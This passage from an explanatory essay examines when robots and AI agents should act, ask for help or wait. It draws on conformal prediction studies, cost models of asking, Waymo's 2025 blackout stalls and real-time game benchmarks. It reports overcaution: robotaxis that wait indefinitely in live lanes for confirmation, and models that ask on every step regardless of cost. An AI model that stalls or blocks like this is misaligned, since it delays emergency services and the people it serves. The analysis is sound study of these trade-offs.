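Suppose the cutoff is 0.2. If the model gives 0.45 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both stay in the set and the robot asks the person which to use. If it gives 0.75 to the plastic bowl and less than 0.2 to everything else, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking. When several options are left, the person can choose the right one, so the robot fails only if the right option is missing from the set.

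The robot is guaranteed to complete at least 85% of new tasks, with a 1% chance that the practice set was too unrepresentative for this to hold. The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out the step. The new tasks must also come from the same distribution as the practice tasks, because the cutoff stays fixed. Conformal Decision Theory instead adjusts a robot's caution as it works.

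The 85% target is also an average over all tasks, including those where the robot asks. In the kitchen trials, it asked in 67% of tasks. If all its planning errors were in the other 33%, it could be wrong in 45% of the tasks it did without asking and still meet the target.

Ren and colleagues compared their method with one that adds options to the set until the options' scores add up to a chosen total. They tuned both methods to make equally good plans in simulation and then ran them on real robots.

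| Task | Method | How often the robot asked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table | Conformal prediction | 58% of steps | 74% |
| | Adding up scores | 72% of steps | 72% |
| | Never asking | 0% | 38% |
| Kitchen tasks | Conformal prediction | 67% of tasks | 76% |
| | Adding up scores | 81% of tasks | 75% |
| | Never asking | 0% | 51% |

Across all the experiments, conformal prediction reduced requests for help by 10% to 24% compared with another way of asking, but the robot still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary home might ask less. With a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, the software still met the target but asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks.

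The method assigns no penalty to asking a question or waiting. It also applies the same target to every mistake, whether the robot fetches the wrong drink or microwaves a metal bowl.

### Act, look again or ask

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that control robots, argues that the consequences of a mistake should influence whether a robot acts when it is uncertain. An uncertain action may be worth trying if the robot can undo it, but the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if it can't. The robot should also consider the drawbacks of making another observation and whether it would settle the question.

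Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, quantify a similar choice. A simulated robot arm has failed at a task, for example by dropping an object, and must choose a repair. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and asking a person adds 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a vague answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the average is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act. The two averages are equal at about 59%.

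Pathak and Krishna varied the price of a question but not the price of a wrong repair. Their formula can show the effect of reversibility too:

| Added cost of a wrong repair | The robot should ask if its diagnosis is less likely to be right than |
|---|---|
| 2 (easy to undo) | Never ask |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 (the study's value) | 59% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 100 (almost impossible to undo) | 91% |

However bad a wrong repair is, the threshold never goes above 94%, because the person is sometimes wrong as well.

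Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to six fairly small open models that process images and text. When the penalty for a question was 1 or 3, the best policy for most of them was to ask every time. When it was 6 or 10, the best policy was never to ask. How often the models asked did not track the penalty. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time even when the penalty was 10, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases. Their stated confidence was no help, since Qwen reported 50 out of 100 for every dropped object. In some tests, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the start almost eliminated refusals to diagnose. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on a model's measured accuracy instead of its stated confidence.

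Often the robot didn't need to ask a person. The camera images showed little about why an object had slipped, but a simple classifier using the force sensors in the wrist and gripper identified the cause 99% of the time. When the researchers gave the models a ten-line summary of the force data, four of the six did better than always guessing the most common cause. Checking this summary carried a penalty of only 0.5, and for four models it was the best choice once the penalty for asking a person was 6 or more.

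Answers also helped less when people didn't use the robot's vocabulary. When the scripted person said something like "it kept sliding right out of the fingers" instead of naming a listed cause, Qwen's success rate after asking fell from 79% to 54%.

In other studies, language models ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which ten models showed a consistent "under-clarification bias" that got worse as conversations went on. It also describes a test in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. Making every agent more reluctant to ask would therefore be a mistake.

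A better remedy is to calculate how useful each question is. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents compare the expected benefit of an answer with the mental effort it demands of the user. In four areas, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence threshold, without any tuning. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a test in which software calculates exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. An agent does well on the test by asking only about facts that could change that decision.

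None of these studies includes time pressure. They may penalize the agent for asking a question, but the penalty doesn't grow while the agent waits, and the situation doesn't change.

### Waiting for a busy person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents working for one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. Each agent lacks a fact it needs, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It can search old records, ask the person or get on with other work. Every period that a task remains unfinished adds a cost.

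An agent can go on searching after it has asked and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. While the person is unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

(chance of success) × (cost of the person's time + cost of delay per period × average wait) > cost of the search

Suppose the penalty is 1 for taking the person's time, 1 for each period of delay, and 0.1 for a search. If the person is available half the time, the average wait is two periods, and searching is worthwhile if it has more than a 3.3% chance of success. If the person is available a quarter of the time, that threshold falls to 2%.

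An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. In one setting Wang and colleagues studied, the person had a 50% chance of having to answer under the best policy, and adding one unit of work raised that chance to 75%. An agent that asks more questions is therefore not necessarily worse.

Each question also delays other agents waiting for the same person, as happened to Waymo's robotaxis during the San Francisco blackout in 2025. Wang and colleagues designed a policy that counts this delay against each question. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, it lowered total cost by 18% to 31% on average compared with three simple rules, including "always ask" and "search once before asking".

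In a further test, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose suppliers. When searching was expensive and the person was rarely available, the policy cost 11% less on average than one that ignored the queue, but this average covers only ten groups of tasks, and the saving varied widely between them. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, the two policies cost the same.

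The model penalizes delay at a constant rate but sets no deadline, and the situation doesn't change while the agents wait. An agent also can't act on its best guess and correct the result later, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doing so is an option in practice.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) finds that the value of an answer depends on which detail is missing and how far the work has got when the answer arrives. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a penalty for interruptions that is highest just after it has asked a question and falls as time passes. This protects the person from repeated questions, but it also favors waiting, which is wrong for an urgent task.

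*Learning to Trust* (2025) includes a game called Tag, in which an agent has to catch a moving target and can, for a fee, ask for advice on its next move. The agent stands still while it asks, but the target keeps moving, so asking can let the target get further away. In RockSample, another of the study's tasks, nothing changes while the agent asks, so the fee is the only drawback.

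## Waymo's robotaxi in the San Francisco blackout, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis began sending requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross the dark junctions. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited and added to the traffic jams, and an ambulance that encountered a stalled Waymo car arrived 40 minutes late. A request that normally delays one car by a few seconds can hold up a whole fleet in a blackout, because many cars send requests to the same staff at once.

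### From dark signals to suspended service

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city. The times below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. One is from Waymo (2026). The other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) wrote for itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

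| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
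| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a fire crew on its way to a different fire |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | Reports of robotaxis causing trouble reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the outage area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other 63, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The SFCTA confused stops with cars when it wrote in its summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

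Waymo points out that not all of these stops happened at dark signals, since the total includes cars held up by heavy traffic or other drivers. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings.

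Waymo has not told the public how long the stops lasted. This is the most important number, because a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each add one to the total. The CPUC asked for it in January 2026, and Waymo gave the number of stops but not their length. City supervisors asked again at a hearing on 2 March, and the company declined to say. The city can't work out the durations from the detailed reports Waymo sends to the CPUC, because Waymo claims confidentiality for them.

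### Why the cars asked

At a dark traffic light, a Waymo car follows the rule for human drivers and treats the intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should go, and waits for the answer. The assistant doesn't steer the car. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the assistant sends the car a signal about the safest action, and the car then typically proceeds.

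Waymo said it had introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages. When a fleet is new and small, staff can answer its requests quickly, and engineers have little evidence about how the cars behave at unusual junctions. By 2025 the fleet was larger and engineers had more evidence, but Waymo had not changed the checks.

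One passenger, Michele Riva, told Fortune (2025) that his car kept moving through a quieter area during the outage, even with people crossing the street. A minute from his destination, it stopped without warning at a "very dense intersection" where the lights were out. His account doesn't show whether the car was waiting for an answer. A cautious car can also stop among pedestrians for the same reasons robots freeze in crowds.

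Waymo does not report in its filing how often assistants told a car not to cross, but it does state that the cars can recognise inactive signals confidently in most contexts. The check was probably a reasonable guard against a rare mistake when the answer took seconds, but it was much less reasonable when the answer took many minutes. The cars nevertheless had no rule for giving up. According to the filing, they "wait until their requests are addressed".

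### How the queue grows

Suppose a fleet normally sends 10 requests a minute and its staff can answer 15 (these figures are invented). One car is unsure about a badly parked van, another about a fallen branch. Because these doubts are unrelated, the number of requests usually stays between about 4 and 16 a minute. Staff occasionally fall behind for a minute and then catch up.

In a blackout, many robotaxis become uncertain at the same time and for the same reason. If requests rise to 20 a minute and staff can answer only 15, the backlog grows by five requests every minute.

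| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 50 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 30 | 150 | 10 minutes |
| 60 | 300 | 20 minutes |

The staff are working as fast as ever and each car is behaving as it would on a normal day, so no test of a single car would reveal the problem.

The example leaves out two effects that matter on a real street. A waiting car can't send another request, so a small fleet's queue would eventually stop growing. But waiting cars also block other cars, which then need help. If the congestion raised requests from 20 a minute to 25, the queue would grow twice as fast.

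When requests fall back to 10 a minute, staff can clear only five waiting cars a minute, so the queue of 300 takes another hour to clear. By then the cars have waited a total of 300 hours. If the company had spotted the surge after 10 minutes and stopped the extra requests, the queue would have peaked at 50 cars and cleared in another 10 minutes, for a total wait of just over 8 hours. Responding six times sooner cuts the total wait by a factor of 36, because the queue's peak and its duration both fall by a factor of six.

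Waymo suspended service in San Francisco about 55 minutes after requests surged. The suspension did not clear the streets, because Waymo still had to park its cars or bring them back. That fits the city's finding that reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., although darkness and evening traffic may also have contributed to the peak.

In the example, a company could deal with the surge in several ways:

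- **Hire more staff.** A third more would be enough, but they would have little to do on most days, and a worse emergency would overwhelm them too.
- **Answer the urgent requests first.** An assistant becomes free every four seconds, so a car blocking an ambulance could get an answer almost immediately. The average wait stays the same, and somebody has to know which car is in the way.
- **Set a time limit.** If a car that has waited one minute crosses as it would at a four-way stop, about 20 cars are waiting at any moment instead of 300. A quarter of the cars cross without confirmation, or 300 an hour. If staff would have refused one request in a thousand, that means one mistaken crossing about every three hours, by a car that is still watching for traffic.
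- **Answer once for everyone.** Most of the cars are asking about the same power cut, so one person can confirm it and tell the whole fleet.

### Ambulances, fire crews and buses

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The fire department recorded three incidents that affected its work: the car at the substation, the ambulance and the fire crew.

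Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also had a queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. This second queue made the first one more harmful, because the dispatchers were the people who knew which cars were blocking something urgent. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's management directly. Something similar had happened on a smaller scale on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

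Waymo and the city describe the scale of the obstruction differently. In January, a Waymo representative told the CPUC that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four and believes many more went unrecorded because its staff were busy.

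But SFMTA concedes that it cannot separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout using its records. Emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis. In its filing, the agency doesn't say what happened to the patient who was waiting for the ambulance, or whether either fire got worse.

The backlog of requests can't explain every incident. The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m., nearly three hours before the surge that Waymo describes. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the March hearing that problems with the robotaxis had begun "almost immediately". Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. Both accounts could be true if the early obstructions had other causes, but neither side has published enough detail to show whether they did.

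### The critics and Waymo's reply

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. They had stopped and asked for help when unsure, as such cars generally do. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, he stressed how many cars were asking for help at once. Koopman is right that the shortage was in operations, but the cars were also designed to wait in the road until they got an answer. That is a fault in the software's specification, even if the software followed it perfectly.

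Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, focuses on that fault in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has argued for years that the industry's term "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum standard, so that stopping in a live traffic lane doesn't automatically qualify. In the usual classification, a Level 4 car handles its own fallback, while a Level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith says that a car arguably belongs in Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help where a human driver wouldn't pause.

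Before Waymo had explained what happened, Smith also suspected that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests were inadequate. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software handles each car separately.

All of this was foreseeable. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that account for the possibility that remote assistants will be overwhelmed. Smart Cities Dive reports that a paper Wansley co-wrote in October 2025, two months before the blackout, proposed requiring companies to take part in simulated emergencies.

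Waymo apologised at the March hearing. Its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Cooper said Waymo had not stopped the service immediately because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. The company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It would not give the ratio of assistants to cars or say when it would have more capacity. In its January filing, Waymo had argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC's rulemaking to address.

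Waymo now has an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals surge, and it can inform its cars that lights in a region are off because of a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a product director, said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also told supervisors that it had created a way to prioritize operational problems.

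The remedy for dark signals doesn't help with other hazards, though. Waymo paused its San Francisco service again on 18 November 2026, after several cars that couldn't get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Refusing to drive into deep water is usually correct, but the car then needs another route or a safe place to wait, and a storm can leave many cars needing one at the same time.

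### Rules on response times

In 2024, before the blackout, California passed a law on response times, AB 1777. Since 1 July 2026, it has required companies to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. Staff who know the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When officials close an area electronically, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can also now limit a company's fleet size or operating area, whereas previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

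Answering a call quickly does not ensure that the car is moved quickly. City staff first asked Waymo to remove the car blocking the ambulance at 5:28 p.m., and 27 minutes later they were calling again to ask when its field team would arrive. The 30-second rule covers calls from emergency officials but not requests from the cars. According to the Assembly's paper, the rules for remote assistants cover training, licences and duties, but don't set a staffing level or limit how long a car can wait for help. Senator Ed Markey (2026) asked the federal regulator in March to investigate remote assistance, after finding that companies' standards varied widely.

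California's new reporting rule has a similar gap. A company must report each "vehicle immobilization" to the DMV, including how long it lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of its cars stopped at once. But a stop counts only if it is in a live lane and a person has to retrieve or drive the car. About 1,530 of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout ended with the car driving on by itself, so they would not have counted, however long they lasted. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, deals with permits, exemptions and airports and has no section on the blackout. The wider proceeding is still open.

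Texas passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2025. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run these vehicles commercially, and they must give the state a plan for how emergency services should deal with them. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the rules to robotaxis that blocked first responders. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. This requirement does not cover a car that is waiting for confirmation, because its system has not failed. The department is also unlikely to act unless a vehicle's operation has caused, or could cause, serious injury or death. That test might cover a blocked ambulance but would not cover an ordinary traffic jam.

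In a letter to all developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026, the federal regulator said it had found "a clear pattern" of such cars interfering with first responders over several months, and called it unacceptable (NHTSA, 2026). It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and promised to meet the companies by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter gave no count of incidents and named no company, but according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, the details pointed to Waymo, which has the largest US fleet.

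### Obstruction that isn't hesitation

NHTSA's letter covers two opposite kinds of mistake. Some cars blocked ambulances and firefighters, which can result from too much caution. Others should have stopped sooner but drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

Several of Waymo's other recent problems are also of the second kind. In November 2026, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). That month, NHTSA was also investigating whether the cars still passed stopped school buses after a 2025 recall meant to prevent it (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Making the cars less cautious everywhere in response to the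 blackout would probably have made these failures worse.

A robotaxi may stop for reasons other than uncertainty. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Better confidence estimates would not have helped in either case. Preventing a repeat of the Presidio gridlock calls for more battery charge in reserve and fewer cars in one place.

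### The crash record

Waymo's cars appear to have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. At the March hearing, the company said that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers did. This is Waymo's own figure, and the report of the hearing doesn't give the number of crashes behind it.

According to federal records cited in the Assembly's paper, companies across the industry reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026. Since reporting began in 2021, 218 crashes have involved injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious, and two people have died. These totals combine several companies' fleets and don't show who was at fault, so they can't confirm or refute the 88%.

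Crash statistics also leave out the harm that stalled cars do. They would not count a patient who died because a robotaxi held up the ambulance. The defibrillator trials avoided this problem by counting deaths from every cause, but nobody has a comparable figure for robotaxis. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that concluded that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while disrupting emergency services in new ways. A large fall in serious crashes could easily outweigh a few delayed ambulances, but it wouldn't make the delays necessary, since Waymo can remove a needless wait at a dark signal without making its cars worse at avoiding collisions.

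### When pulling over was the mistake

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had trouble with stalled cars before Waymo did. In August 2023, its cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and the company halved its fleet at the request of California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Two months later, a Cruise car did much more harm when it dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

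On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The pedestrian landed in the path of a Cruise car, which stopped but then tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise lost its driverless permit after claims that it had misled officials by pausing the video of the crash before the dragging began. It never got the permit back, and its robotaxi service did not return.

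Pulling over is normally a better fallback than stopping in a lane, and it would have been better for many of the cars in the blackout. After a collision, however, moving could do more harm than blocking the lane, because someone may be trapped under the car. Suppose that dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for several minutes. By the threshold rule for a single decision, the car should stay where it is if the chance that someone is underneath is more than about 1 in 10,000. A car that has just hit a pedestrian can hardly rule out a chance that small, so it should wait for a person to check, even if that takes 20 minutes.

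## Language-model agents that reason while the situation changes

Unlike a robotaxi waiting for a remote assistant, an agent built on a large language model can lose time on its own, because many models write out long chains of reasoning before they choose an action. This delay is harmless when the agent is proving a theorem, but it can get the agent killed in a video game that keeps running while it reasons.

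*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game Snake. A model correctly judged that turning left was safe, but it took 824 milliseconds to answer, and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By the time the turn took effect, the snake had moved one square further down, and turning left from there led it into a deadly decoy.

### Tests that stop the clock

Most tests of agents would have missed that failure, because they pause the environment while the model thinks. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, describe the two kinds of test as loops. The usual one is *synchronous*:

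1. The agent receives the current state.
2. It reasons for as long as it needs and chooses an action.
3. The environment carries out the action, changes, and returns to step 1.

In the real-time loop, the environment changes on its own schedule:

1. The agent receives the current state and starts reasoning.
2. A fixed interval passes.
3. If the agent has chosen an action, the environment carries it out. If not, the environment applies a *null action*.
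4. The environment changes either way, and the loop returns to step 1.

The second loop has a *live clock*, meaning the environment keeps changing while the agent decides. If the agent always finishes within the interval, the two loops are the same.

When an agent doesn't decide in time, the null action serves as a fallback that the agent didn't choose. In Frogger, a frog that does nothing stays in its lane, where a car may hit it. In the tests in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a snake without instructions keeps going in the same direction, while a cook in a kitchen game stands idle. The harm from slow reasoning therefore depends partly on the default action the designer chose.

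Pausing the environment is reasonable for tasks such as coding, where nothing changes while the agent works. It also keeps a slow internet connection from affecting the score. But the practice has spread to tests of games and robots. Of the 14 other benchmarks that Pan and colleagues reviewed, only four fully let the environment change while the model was deciding.

### Long reasoning and doubt

A model may reason at length because a problem has many steps, not because it is in doubt, and it may end up more certain than it should be. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on a large set of yes-or-no, multiple-choice and rating questions. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens (the fragments of text it produces one at a time) raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 75.6%, but raised its average confidence from 81.4% to 97.4%. The extra reasoning roughly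 doubled the model's overconfidence, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 11 points to 22.

Rechecking and reconsidering make some reasoning longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews one study in which the model DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to problem framings it had already explored. In another, when models answered wrongly, they used 225% more tokens than when they answered correctly and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. The researchers called this "underthinking" because the models dropped each idea too early, even though they wrote more.

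Discouraging a model from rechecking might shorten some answers, but it won't shorten a calculation that needs 50 steps.

### RealtimeBench

Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench to measure how well language models play games that don't pause while the model reasons. It has 180 tasks, 30 in each of six games: Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple (running and dodging barriers), River (steering and shooting) and Bird (flapping through gaps between pipes). The model receives a text description of the game and a list of legal moves. Until it answers, the game continues under the model's previous instruction. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 means reaching a fixed target, such as passing 25 pipes in Bird.

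The main comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which reasons before answering and took about 19 seconds per response, and TypeSafe AI's Jev, a *decision model* that took about half a second. A decision model gives a probability for each option on a list without writing any text. Each score is an average over ten test tasks.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
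|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 |
| Temple | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 |
| River | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 |
| Bird | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 |
| **Average** | **43.85** | **1.51** | **28.31** | **13.51** |

When the games paused for each answer, GPT-6.1-sol came first in every game except River. When the games kept running, it kept only about 3% of its average score, while Jev kept about half. In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol typically took 14 seconds to answer, during which the snake moved 21 times.

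Jev's score in Bird hardly changed. Each option in that game is a schedule of flaps, which keeps running while the model works on its next answer. Pan and colleagues suggest that this made Jev less sensitive to delay, though they didn't test the explanation separately. The schedules didn't protect GPT-6.1-sol, whose delays were much longer.

Speed alone wasn't enough either. GLiClass, a small model that answered faster than Jev on average, scored only 4.42. StartLux 27B was slower than Jev, at 0.82 seconds per answer, but scored 16.62, the highest of any model without extra instructions. Whether Jev was fast enough also depended on the pace of the games. When Pan and colleagues doubled their speed, Jev's average score fell to 6.6.

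Pan and colleagues ran GPT-6.1-sol only at medium effort, so the benchmark doesn't show how it would do if it reasoned less. They also tested two language models sold for their speed. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed scored 5.95 at 1.6 seconds per answer, and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, scored 2.44 at 7.7 seconds. Both did better than GPT-6.1-sol but much worse than Jev.

### Lessons written between games

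A slow model can still be useful if it does its thinking before the game starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol teach Jev in four steps:

1. Jev plays ten practice tasks in each game at live speed, and the software records what went wrong.
2. GPT-6.1-sol studies the failures, returns to saved moments in the games, and tries other moves with the game paused or slowed down.
3. It drafts written instructions. Jev tries them at live speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them.
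4. The new instructions replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's average score on ten separate tasks.

The lessons are short and specific. In Mario, the player should release the jump button before starting another jump. In Snake, it should keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev follows these rules without contacting its teacher during play.

Two rounds of lessons raised Jev's average score on the test tasks from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The second-round lessons for Mario and Temple failed the check in step 4, so Jev kept the first-round lessons for those two games.

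After one round, Jev scored highest, at 19.35, when both it and its teacher, GPT-6.1-sol, had practiced. When the teacher wrote lessons only from studying the failures, Jev scored 13.08, slightly below where it started. Adding only the teacher's practice gave 14.14, and adding only Jev's gave 13.07. The versions didn't all get the same amount of practice, so some of the difference may come from the extra attempts.

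The lessons also helped three other models, but unevenly. StartLux 4B's average score roughly doubled, from 12.22 to 25.05, and about four-fifths of that gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2 to 65. StartLux 27B improved overall but got worse at Tetris and Temple. Even with its lessons, Jev scored lower with the clock running than it had without lessons when the games were paused.

### Training a model against the clock

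Schneider and colleagues changed the model itself. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to play Frogger and Snake by trial and error, and combined three techniques:

- **Real-time practice.** The model trains in the real-time loop, so it experiences what happens when it thinks for too long.
- **New observations during reasoning.** The software adds each new state to the model's context as soon as the game changes. The model can then revise a plan halfway through instead of finishing one for a situation that no longer exists.
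- **A clock that speeds up gradually.** Training starts with 1,600 tokens between changes, and the interval gets shorter every 40 training steps. To reach 50 tokens after 640 steps, each interval has to be about 20% shorter than the one before.

They added the techniques one at a time and measured the average reward in Snake, where 1 is a perfect score. The time between changes in the game is measured in tokens, so the agent has the least time at 50 tokens.

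| Training | Familiar tasks: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 | New task: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous only | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| With real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Adding new observations | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adding the gradual clock | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Real-time practice helped at every speed. New observations helped most when the model had 200 tokens, perhaps because with fewer tokens it had little time to use the observations. The gradual clock made a difference mainly at the tighter settings. Because Schneider and colleagues added the techniques in only one order, the table doesn't show what each would achieve alone.

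In both games, the synchronous model lost at least 97% of its reward when the clock was shortened from 400 tokens to 50. The model with all three techniques lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones. Schneider and colleagues also trained a model that acts immediately, without reasoning. The clock didn't affect this model, but the one trained with all three techniques matched or beat it at every speed and scored 33% higher on average on familiar tasks. Even 50 tokens, a few sentences at most, were enough for some useful reasoning.

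Another model trained with a fixed cap on its reasoning, so it always had to act before the game changed. The methods failed in different ways on a new Frogger task, in which the frog had to cross the road and return:

| Training | Tokens between changes | Failed by acting too late | Failed by a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
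| Fixed cap | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| All three techniques | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The synchronous model never lost through a wrong move, but on the tightest clock it lost every game by acting too late. The fixed cap eliminated those delays but replaced most of them with bad moves. The third model learned from experience when further reasoning was worth the time, and it did best on the tight clock. With 400 tokens available, however, the fixed cap won slightly more often.

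### Running a fast and a slow model together

Wen and colleagues avoided retraining by running two models in parallel. In their system, AgileThinker, the slow model DeepSeek-R1 works on a long plan without interruption. Shortly before each change in the game, the faster DeepSeek-V3 reads the latest state and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses a move. The agent therefore always has an action ready, even when R1 hasn't finished its plan.

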